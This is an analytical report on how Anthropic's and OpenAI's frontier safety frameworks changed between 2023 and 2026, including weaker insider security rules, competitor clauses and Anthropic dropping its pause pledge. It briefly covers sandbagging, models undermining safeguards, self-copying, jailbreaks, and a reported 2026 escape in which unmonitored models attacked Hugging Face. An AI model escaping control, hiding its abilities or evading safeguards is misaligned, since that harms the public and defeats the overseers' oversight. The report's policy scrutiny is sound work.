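Anthropic and Lovely were both partly right. In version 2.1, Anthropic had added a threshold called CBRN-4, which a model reaches if it substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons. Anthropic's working definition was that the model enables a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to come close to the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4, so its reply to Lovely was accurate about thresholds.

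The company had also split its AI research threshold in two. AI R&D-4, the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work, requires only ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own are acceptably low. AI R&D-5, the ability to dramatically speed up AI development, requires at least ASL-4 security. Version 2.0 had set ASL-3 security as the minimum for both abilities, though Anthropic expected to need more. The split therefore made the requirement stricter for AI R&D-5 and lowered the security Anthropic expected to need for AI R&D-4.

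Lovely was right that the policy contained no ASL-4 warning tests. An Anthropic employee later pointed out that the company had tested Opus 4 against CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 before releasing it, and had described those tests in the model's system card. But the 2023 promise required the tests earlier, before Anthropic trained the model past the point at which it triggered the ASL-3 tests, and outsiders do not know when training reached that point. Anthropic had also not yet worked out the ASL-4 safeguards, although it is debatable whether the promise to "define ASL-4" covered them.

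Anthropic's stated reason is specific and can be checked against the policy. CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 share a number but require different safeguards, so a promise that assumed one set of safeguards per level did need rewriting. This does not explain why the deadline had to be removed. Anthropic could have promised to write the tests for each higher threshold before training a model past the one below. It had warned in 2023 that accurate ASL-4 tests might be hard to develop, which suggests that the deadline was an over-promise. The rest of the change was a refinement. There is little sign of competitive pressure, since the company did not mention rivals and released version 2.1 more than seven weeks before Opus 4. Anthropic's silence in October 2024 was the weakest part of its conduct.

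### The insider footnote

In version 2.0, Anthropic required ASL-3 security to protect a model's weights from its own employees, among others. In a footnote, it promised controls against "most insider risk", except from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic rewrote the footnote to promise controls only against "basic" insider risk and to exclude insiders who were either "sophisticated" or working for a state.

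The new footnote defines "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders by their access, not their skill. A basic insider has no access to "systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider has permanent access to them or can request temporary access. A skilled hacker with no access is therefore a basic insider. An employee who has no access now but can request it temporarily fits both definitions.

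The ASL-3 standard therefore stopped covering the employees who are best placed to steal a model. The effect of this change depends on how many such employees there are, which Anthropic did not say. In the security plans it published in October 2024, Anthropic intended to replace permanent high-level access to the weights with temporary access that another employee had to approve. Most people who work with the weights would then be able to request temporary access, so the exception would cover them. Anthropic may still have strong controls on these employees, but ASL-3 no longer requires controls that can stop them from stealing a model.

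In the change log, Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two thresholds that require ASL-3 security. At CBRN-3, it said, the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's refusals on almost any subject, is more likely to cause this than theft. Anthropic added that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, so they did not affect the risk much. At AI R&D-4, it said, the main danger is that an AI system sabotages the company from inside, which does not require stealing the weights.

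These reasons are only partly convincing. A jailbreak may well be more likely than a theft, but if a thief put the weights online, a single theft could give anyone a copy without safeguards. Anthropic had written in version 1.0 that someone could almost certainly remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, for less than 1 per cent of the cost of training. The argument about jailbreaks would also justify weaker protection against outside criminals, whom the standard still covers.

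The reason for AI R&D-4 is hard to reconcile with version 2.0, in which Anthropic had expected, seven months earlier, that a model able to automate a junior researcher's work would need protection even against theft by states. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a hostile or less careful developer could use such a stolen model to speed up its own research.

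Greenblatt also questioned whether Anthropic's security would stop the attackers who remained in scope. Criminal groups often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic's security cannot stop an engineer from stealing the weights, it may not stop a criminal using that engineer's account.

### Had Anthropic already broken its own policy?

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Greenblatt argued that this timing suggested Anthropic had already breached the policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold. If its security had met the original standard, Anthropic would have had little reason to lower that standard just before the release. Its security may therefore have met only the new standard, in which case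 Anthropic was out of compliance until version 2.2 took effect.

Greenblatt acknowledged that there were innocent explanations. Anthropic might have briefly met the old standard with measures that were too expensive to keep up. A late security review might have found a weakness, which the company covered with temporary measures until it amended the policy. Or Anthropic might have reached its decision about Opus 4 only after 14 May. Greenblatt hoped the last explanation was wrong, because it would mean that Anthropic had decided about a week before the release, and possibly that it had waited for the standard to be lowered.

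Under the policy's provision for interim measures, Anthropic could have used equally strong temporary measures if it had needed only a few more weeks to meet the old standard. It amended the policy instead, which suggests that it did not intend to meet the old standard for this model at all. The company may have found the standard too expensive, or sincerely thought it pointless.

Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had started putting ASL-3 in place before any model needed it, because it expected that one soon would. Anthropic is therefore less likely to have changed the standard in a panic. It also had time to find out which parts of the standard it could not easily meet, and could have amended them months before a release depended on them.

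Outsiders cannot settle the question because they do not know when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out CBRN-3, what security it had in place that day, whether it used interim measures, or how many employees the new exception covers. Greenblatt thought that a temporary lapse in security for Opus 4 would not have been very dangerous in itself, and was more troubled by how much the public had to take on trust.

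A later dispute showed how unclear the standard remained. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that the company was probably still in breach. ASL-3 security has to withstand corporate espionage teams. Google, Microsoft and Amazon host Anthropic's models in their data centres, and Habryka doubted that Anthropic could stop a team backed by senior executives at one of those companies. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did elsewhere. Another person at Anthropic had assumed that a "sophisticated insider" was someone authorised to access the weights themselves, and still did not know, after asking around, why the footnote was different.

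Of all the changes in these three revisions, the footnote is the most consistent with race pressure. Anthropic loosened a requirement just as it was about to apply to a model for the first time, and did not replace it with anything equally strong. Anthropic disclosed this change better than the earlier ones, publishing a marked-up copy of the policy and saying openly that it was excluding more people, but it called the revision "minor" and did not mention rivals.

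Over-promising explains the footnote almost as well. A model is hard to protect from the engineers who work on it every day. A company might have to make a second person inspect every command that touches the weights, or disconnect its offices from the internet. Such precautions would slow any company's research, and they put it at a greater disadvantage when competitors do without them, so the two explanations overlap. Race pressure is somewhat more likely than not to have contributed. A breach of the policy before 14 May is plausible but unproven. Confirming or ruling it out would require Anthropic's internal records of its decision on Opus 4 and of the security it had in place that day.

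## OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a beta on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. Zhu found 42 material changes between the two. Thirty weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere; two strengthened one; and ten added something new. The count weights a cancelled safety drill the same as a new rule for releasing models, so it is a poor measure of how much protection OpenAI gave up.

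OpenAI would have had reason to rewrite the beta version of its framework even if it had no competitors. It called its own risk thresholds "speculative", and its sample scorecard had "X%" where the test results would go. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that the document existed but found it very vague.

### When OpenAI may release a model

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They rated each model with and without safeguards, and OpenAI could release it only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place.

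Version 2 has only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI can release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under the beta, OpenAI could also release a model that was high-risk without safeguards, provided the safeguards brought it down to medium. One of the beta's example scenarios describes this for a very persuasive model. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, made the change sound larger than it was by reporting that the company would now consider releasing high-risk models, having previously ruled out anything above medium.

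The larger change is in how OpenAI decides whether safeguards are good enough. Under the beta, staff repeated the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on. OpenAI now calls that approach "flawed", with some justification. A model that knows how to make a pathogen but refuses to explain it looks safe if testers fail to get past the refusals, although someone else may succeed a week later. If the testers succeed, the model looks dangerous even if OpenAI would notice such a user and close the account within minutes, because a capability test can't measure that kind of monitoring.

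In version 2, staff write a Safeguards Report instead. They list the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm, match each one to safeguards, present evidence that these work, and estimate the remaining risk. To show that misuse is under control, they can argue that users cannot get dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. They also have to consider a model that causes harm on its own initiative, which the beta covered in much less detail. A separate Capabilities Report records what the model can do. OpenAI notes that the two reports parallel Anthropic's.

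The new procedure is more thorough, but it has no fixed pass mark. Staff choose a target for each safeguard, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the remaining risk is low enough, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficient. The requirements for evidence are stronger, but the safeguards in the appendix are only examples. Outsiders could compare a published rating with the limit in the beta, but version 2 has no such limit.

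OpenAI also said it dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they played no operational part in its work. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) had named medium as the current limit for release. Dropping the label did not itself change that limit, since "medium or below" means the same as "below high". But OpenAI also replaced the rule that safeguards had to bring a model below high, which was a real constraint, and called this change a clarification in its change log.

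### When OpenAI must stop developing a model

Under the beta, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or below with safeguards in place. Under version 2, if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard as of April 2025, but it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

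OpenAI also changed what counts as Critical. Under the beta, a model was Critical if it enabled anyone, trained or not, to create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Version 2 omits this test. A model that helped untrained people make a known biological weapon could therefore count as High, and OpenAI could keep developing it and release it with safeguards. In the change log, OpenAI gave general definitions of the two levels but did not mention the omission.

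The critical threshold for AI research also became harder to reach. In the beta, a model reached it if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a way to double the efficiency of computing power. Version 2 requires either a superhuman research agent or a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months, such as making the progress from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in about four weeks. Mowshowitz had already thought the beta's critical thresholds were too high.

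OpenAI made one cybersecurity threshold easier to reach. Under the beta, a model was Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In version 2, "many hardened real-world critical systems" are enough. In 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical because it could do this in many well-protected systems, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. That finding would not have met the beta's test of "all" software, although Astra might have qualified under a separate test for planning and carrying out new kinds of attack.

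### Persuasion, nuclear weapons and autonomy

Version 2 sets capability thresholds only for its three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

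OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It now addresses persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the beta, it had promised to measure persuasion before release and to hold back a model that, even with safeguards, was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". Most of the replacement measures take effect only once people are using the model.

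The experts Goldman and Kahn consulted disagreed about the decision. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or people in authoritarian states. A safety researcher outside OpenAI considered the change reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon.

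These risks are hard to test for. An experiment can show that a chatbot changes people's minds about a political issue, but not whether a campaign using it would swing an election. OpenAI openly announced that it was moving away from such testing, and the latest draft of the EU's code of practice had already made it voluntary.

It put five other dangers into new research categories:

- carrying out long tasks without human direction
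- surviving and copying itself without human help
- deliberately underperforming in tests, known as sandbagging
- undermining safeguards
- helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons

OpenAI promises to study dangers such as self-copying, sandbagging and nuclear weapons, but it sets no capability thresholds for them, and they do not block a release by themselves. This clearly weakens the framework on self-copying, because the beta had rated a model that could survive and replicate in the wild as critical. Sandbagging is a useful addition, because a model that hides its abilities could make every other test misleading. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons out of the tracked categories because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, which makes the risk hard for a private company to measure.

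### Fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training on a narrow set of examples. Goldman and Kahn report that Adler was otherwise happy with the update.

In the beta, OpenAI had promised to test its models without safeguards, after fine-tuning them for a particular kind of misuse. This was meant to show the worst that a determined user could do with a model. Under version 2, staff test a version that almost never refuses, using the best available settings and tools, and adapt the tests to the access an attacker is likely to have. OpenAI's example of when to fine-tune is a model whose weights it plans to release, but at the time it did not release the weights of its leading models.

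Testing a version of a model that does not refuse requests measures the capabilities the model already has, but fine-tuning can add new ones. Someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model, so the promised fine-tuning test addressed a danger that exists even if OpenAI never releases the weights. Version 2 partly covers fine-tuning by customers, since OpenAI may have to repeat its assessment if it starts letting them fine-tune a model.

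The change log supports Adler's use of the word "quietly". In the relevant item, OpenAI says it is providing "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities, but does not mention that it dropped a test.

A footnote in version 2 covers models that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning, distilling or quantising one it has already found to be below High. The new model will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that it is significantly more capable. Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and quantising means storing the weights less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run.

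This is sensible for most compressed copies, which are rarely better than the original. It is riskier for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning is often meant to make a model better at something. The framework also applies to distilled models and small updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains, but staff may miss such gains unless they test for them.

### Outside access and internal reports

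OpenAI also loosened several rules about how often it tests and who sees the results.

| Beta, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 | In the change log? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests throughout training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Tests before release, and during training if OpenAI's forecasts justify them | No |
| Independent audits of test results and safeguards | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | No |
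| Access for outside researchers and governments when models come out | No general commitment | No |
| Monthly risk reports to the leadership and board | No regular report | No |
| Relevant documents go to the board without its having to ask | The board can require documents | No |
| Safety drills about once a year | No commitment to drills | Yes |

The beta committed OpenAI to the audits but let it decide how often they would happen. It also said OpenAI would "continue to enable external research and government access" for its releases. In version 2, OpenAI first decides whether a model needs deeper testing, and even then involves outsiders only "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to ask independent experts for their opinion. Zhu points out that none of the twelve items in the change log mentions the loss of external and government access.

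OpenAI signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 models. Under version 2, OpenAI could stop giving governments this access without breaking the framework.

At least one new rule is stricter, requiring outside auditors to check the security of High models regularly. Zhu judged that OpenAI's own account fully identified 18 of the 42 changes, gave only the general area of another 14, and did not identify the remaining 10.

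### The shortened tests

Shortly before the rewrite, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder.

The beta set no minimum testing time, so a short test did not in itself break a promise. Version 2 suits a faster release schedule. Every model it covers goes through automated tests before release, and if the results stay below preset thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude from them alone that the model is not High. Slower work, such as laboratory studies or testing by human experts, happens only if the group wants more evidence. OpenAI said it needed automated tests because it was releasing better models more often.

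Faster testing reduces *d*, the length of the delay, in the earlier calculation of when a promise holds. A company might shorten its tests because it has found a quicker way to get the same answer, or because it loses so much with each week of delay, *v*, that it will accept a less reliable one. Telling which happened at OpenAI would require running the old and new tests on the same models and comparing the results.

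The Financial Times account therefore suggests that OpenAI valued speed highly, but not that it did so because of rivals. The account also does not show that OpenAI loosened its framework to move faster, although it makes that explanation more likely for changes to rules that would have slowed each release.

### The framework in 2026

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU law. It covers nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation, but sets no capability levels for either. It also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI still considered monitoring after release a better defence against manipulation than testing beforehand. Although the law led OpenAI to address persuasion again, the company did not restore the beta's limit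 on releasing persuasive models.

OpenAI also promised to publish a change log with reasons within 30 days of any material update to this document. The promise does not cover the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could revise the framework again and explain the changes as incompletely as it did in 2025.

That summer, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

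Version 2 offers limited protection against such an accident. It requires security controls while OpenAI develops a High model, but requires safeguards against a model acting on its own only for large-scale internal use or at the Critical level. The beta had promised tests throughout training, which might have shown earlier how capable the model was but would not have contained it. The beta also did not explain how to monitor a model during training.

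In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, and that the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, but the accounts differ on whether the team still exists. In the beta, OpenAI had promised a dedicated team that would write the monthly reports. Version 2 assigns no duties to such a team, so disbanding it would not have broken the framework.

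OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would revise the framework to cover both training and deployment. OpenAI had already slowed some of its training while it improved its safeguards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described OpenAI's current safeguards.

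As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version. In version 2, it promised to review the framework at least once a year but to update it only if necessary, so the lack of a new version does not break that promise.

### Refinement or race pressure?

The timing of the 2025 rewrite fits both explanations. OpenAI published version 2 in the same week that it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. But it had announced in February that a revision was coming, and its staff had used the beta version for 16 months. OpenAI also said that none of its models had yet been capable enough to pose severe risks, but that this would soon change. The release limit was therefore about to start constraining the company, and staff would soon have to design safeguards that worked.

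The Safeguards Reports and the new way of judging safeguards are best explained as refinements. OpenAI identified a specific fault in the old method and replaced that method with a more demanding procedure, although it gave itself more discretion over the result. The stricter cybersecurity threshold is also evidence that OpenAI was not simply removing obstacles to release. Removing persuasion was probably a refinement too, since OpenAI disclosed it and the measurement problem is real, but the company gave up a limit on release without replacing it.

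OpenAI may have dropped the independent audits because it had promised more than it could deliver. In the beta's example scenarios, the audits depend on whether OpenAI can find "qualified and effective auditors", so the company had doubts from the start. Those doubts would justify an exception when no auditor was available, but they do not explain why OpenAI also gained the right to decide whether outside testing was needed.

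Race pressure is a more likely explanation for the weaker rules on fine-tuned models and on testing during training. The original rules took up time and staff. OpenAI replaced them with weaker ones without identifying a fault in either, and left the changes out of its change log. It also cited faster releases as a reason for changing how it tests, and added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. A shortage of testers could also explain the cuts, but OpenAI could have responded to a shortage by releasing models less often.

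## Safeguards that depend on what competitors do

OpenAI's clause about rivals is one of several competitor clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards, or not pause, because of what other developers have done. These clauses are unusually direct evidence about race pressure because the companies bring up competition themselves. They also rest on the argument, which does not depend on anyone wanting to win, that a company's safeguards may no longer prevent much harm once a rival has released a dangerous model without them.

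### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI can use its clause if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not protect it with comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a model could make severe harm much more likely whatever OpenAI does. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires in the same area, such as cybersecurity, if it meets four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival did this.
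- It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back this up.

Under these limits, OpenAI cannot lower its safeguards because of a rumour or forecast about a rival alone, and it cannot lower them all the way to the rival's level. If every company had this clause, they could not keep lowering their safeguards below one another's, but they could all lower them to just above those of the least careful developer. If that developer had almost no safeguards, staying "more protective" would require very little.

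OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and it sets no figure for a "meaningful" increase in risk. Confirming what a rival has done may also be difficult, because companies reveal little about their unreleased models or how well their safeguards work.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. It could therefore accept weaker safeguards because similar models are already available. The four conditions do not apply to this judgment, so OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered its standard, though the comparison might still appear in the reasons it promises to publish for major releases.

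### Similar provisions at other companies

Anthropic had a competitor clause before OpenAI did. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". GovAI quotes Anthropic's example of a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, where AI would help to stop it.

The footnote that Anthropic added in October 2024 was much broader. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

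OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's in two ways. It applies only after a rival has crossed the threshold, and it commits OpenAI to staying safer than that rival. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not promise to press for regulation.

Google DeepMind made a more general reservation in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under its Frontier AI Framework, Meta treats a model's risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes the company lists. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own model did not meet the threshold, even without a separate clause about competitors.

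### The marginal-risk argument

These provisions all rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to existing risk. This reasoning is sometimes sound. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a particular weapon, a second company protects few people by making its own model refuse. Its filters may also block biologists with legitimate questions.

The argument can fail when several companies use it. In an invented example, one company releases an unguarded model that creates a 1.0 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each further unguarded model adds 0.2 percentage points, and each guarded model adds 0.02. Four other companies are about to release similar models. The total risk is 1.08 per cent if they all keep their safeguards and 1.8 per cent if they all drop them.

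Each of the four companies can truthfully say that dropping its safeguards added only 0.18 percentage points of risk, a small fraction of the 1.0 per cent the first company had already created. Together, though, the four added 0.72 points that they could have avoided.

The argument also becomes easier to make each time a company uses it. The first of the four to drop its safeguards raises the total from 1.02 to 1.20 per cent, an increase of about 18 per cent. The last to do so raises it from 1.62 to 1.80 per cent, an increase of only 11 per cent. A company that asks whether it would "meaningfully" increase the overall risk is therefore more likely to answer no if others have already dropped their safeguards.

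A company can also underestimate its own effect by ignoring how others will respond. If the other three companies follow the first one's example, the first is partly responsible for the whole 0.72 points, four times the risk from its own model. Announcing the change, as OpenAI would have to, lets outsiders object, but other companies also learn from it that the baseline has changed.

This argument depends on each additional unguarded model doing additional harm. If a second unguarded model were no more dangerous than a guarded one, the companies would be right to drop their safeguards. That seems unlikely in most cases, because models differ in what they can do and reach different users. The first company might also repair or withdraw its model, leaving four unguarded models whose makers had used the first to justify dropping their safeguards.

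### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic went further than any of these clauses on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped what Anthropic had described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

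Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported, and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Anthropic made this argument more fully in the policy. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

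The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It makes weaker promises about models that could automate AI research. It recommends that developers of such models protect the weights even from the most capable states, roughly Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level itself, but it does promise ambitious research on security, comprehensive logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and better red-teaming.

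Anthropic gave up stronger safeguards that it had promised for the future, but GovAI points out that it did not lower any already in place. Version 2.2 had required at least ASL-4 security for a model that could dramatically speed up AI development, and that requirement is now only a recommendation to the industry.

Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic had faced such a decision two weeks before the rewrite, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. But it said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

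That timing fits race pressure, but the next threshold, AI R&D-4, would have required little new work from Anthropic. The company already had the required security and had just published a report on Opus 4.6 similar to the written case it would have needed. The demanding requirements came at the threshold after that. Staff had also been discussing something like version 3 since January 2025, according to Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, so the rewrite was not a sudden reaction to one model. If Thomas is right, the discussions began before Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2, which both kept the pledge.

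### When Anthropic still promises to delay

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic sets out what it will do in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close to one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
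| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed the rivals' overall safety, and to delay until it can |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Version 3.0 defined a model as "highly capable" if it could compress into one year what would take two years at the average pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic therefore does not promise to delay a model that falls short of that level, even if it could help make biological weapons.

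In the appendix, Anthropic also makes no promise about the situation that worries it most, in which a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. It promises to delay only if nobody is close enough to overtake it or if its rivals are careful too. In both cases, each week of delay should do Anthropic fairly little harm, which means a low *v* in the earlier calculation of when a promise holds.

Anthropic comes close to saying that it would have kept its pledge if its rivals had been under the same rule, which is direct evidence of race pressure. There is no evidence this direct for its earlier changes or for any of OpenAI's. The statement is untested, however, and a company can easily promise to be careful in a situation that may never occur.

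The main alternative explanation is that Anthropic over-promised, but in this case the over-promising was largely a result of competition. Karnofsky argued that the strongest level of security on RAND's scale is not currently achievable, and even Habryka, a persistent critic of the company, called the old policy "obviously unworkable". But Anthropic had pledged to pause if its safeguards were not ready, so being unable to build them was not a reason to abandon the pause. Anthropic considered the pause unworkable mainly because others would carry on.

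### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document alongside the rewrite. The first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). Anthropic says the goals are not "hard commitments", but it promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

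Anthropic has met some of its goals. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal review of how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. A harder goal was to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027, but according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it succeeded in October 2026 with an automated system. This suggests that a public goal can motivate a company even without a threat to stop development. However, Anthropic chose the goals and graded the results, and none of these goals required it to hold back a model.

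Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, the company would estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. GovAI considered this a real improvement, because no other leading company explained its decisions about internal models in a structured way.

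The reports also limit how Anthropic can use the marginal-risk argument. If it believes the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trustees can refuse, although they cannot veto a change to the policy itself.

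This is a stronger internal check than any in OpenAI's clause. But Anthropic does not have to stay safer than the rival it cites or wait for a rival to act. Mowshowitz contrasts this with the 2024 footnote because Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold first.

A report is also a weaker restraint than a pause. GovAI expected the public to react less strongly if Anthropic announced an unacceptably high risk and released the model anyway than if it had paused. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

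### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, it added that it was still free to pause in situations the appendix does not cover, and would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic described this as mostly a clarification. That is fair, because the company had always been free to pause and still did not promise to do so.

Version 3.2 tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, Anthropic redefined its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold previously covered models that could significantly help a capable team, but now covers only those that could replace the scarce, world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit.

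Version 3.4, published in July, both tightened and loosened requirements. Anthropic must now disclose where it has removed material from a public Risk Report. However, it now has to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. It said some information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew.

Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated research, which defines "highly capable" for the promised delays. A model now reaches the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic decided that the speed test requires progress to accelerate overall. If a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI systems doing research made up the difference, the test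 would not be met, even though progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without them.

Anthropic made this revision because it wanted to detect runaway acceleration and expected a steady trend to continue. That reason makes the revision look like a refinement, and Anthropic explained it openly. But the revision also means Anthropic could have very powerful research models without triggering the promise to delay. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4 as the newest.

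### Whether companies have used the clauses

OpenAI would have to disclose any use of its clause, so that should be easy to spot. It would be much harder to tell whether the Safety Advisory Group had accepted weaker safeguards because of what rivals were already offering.

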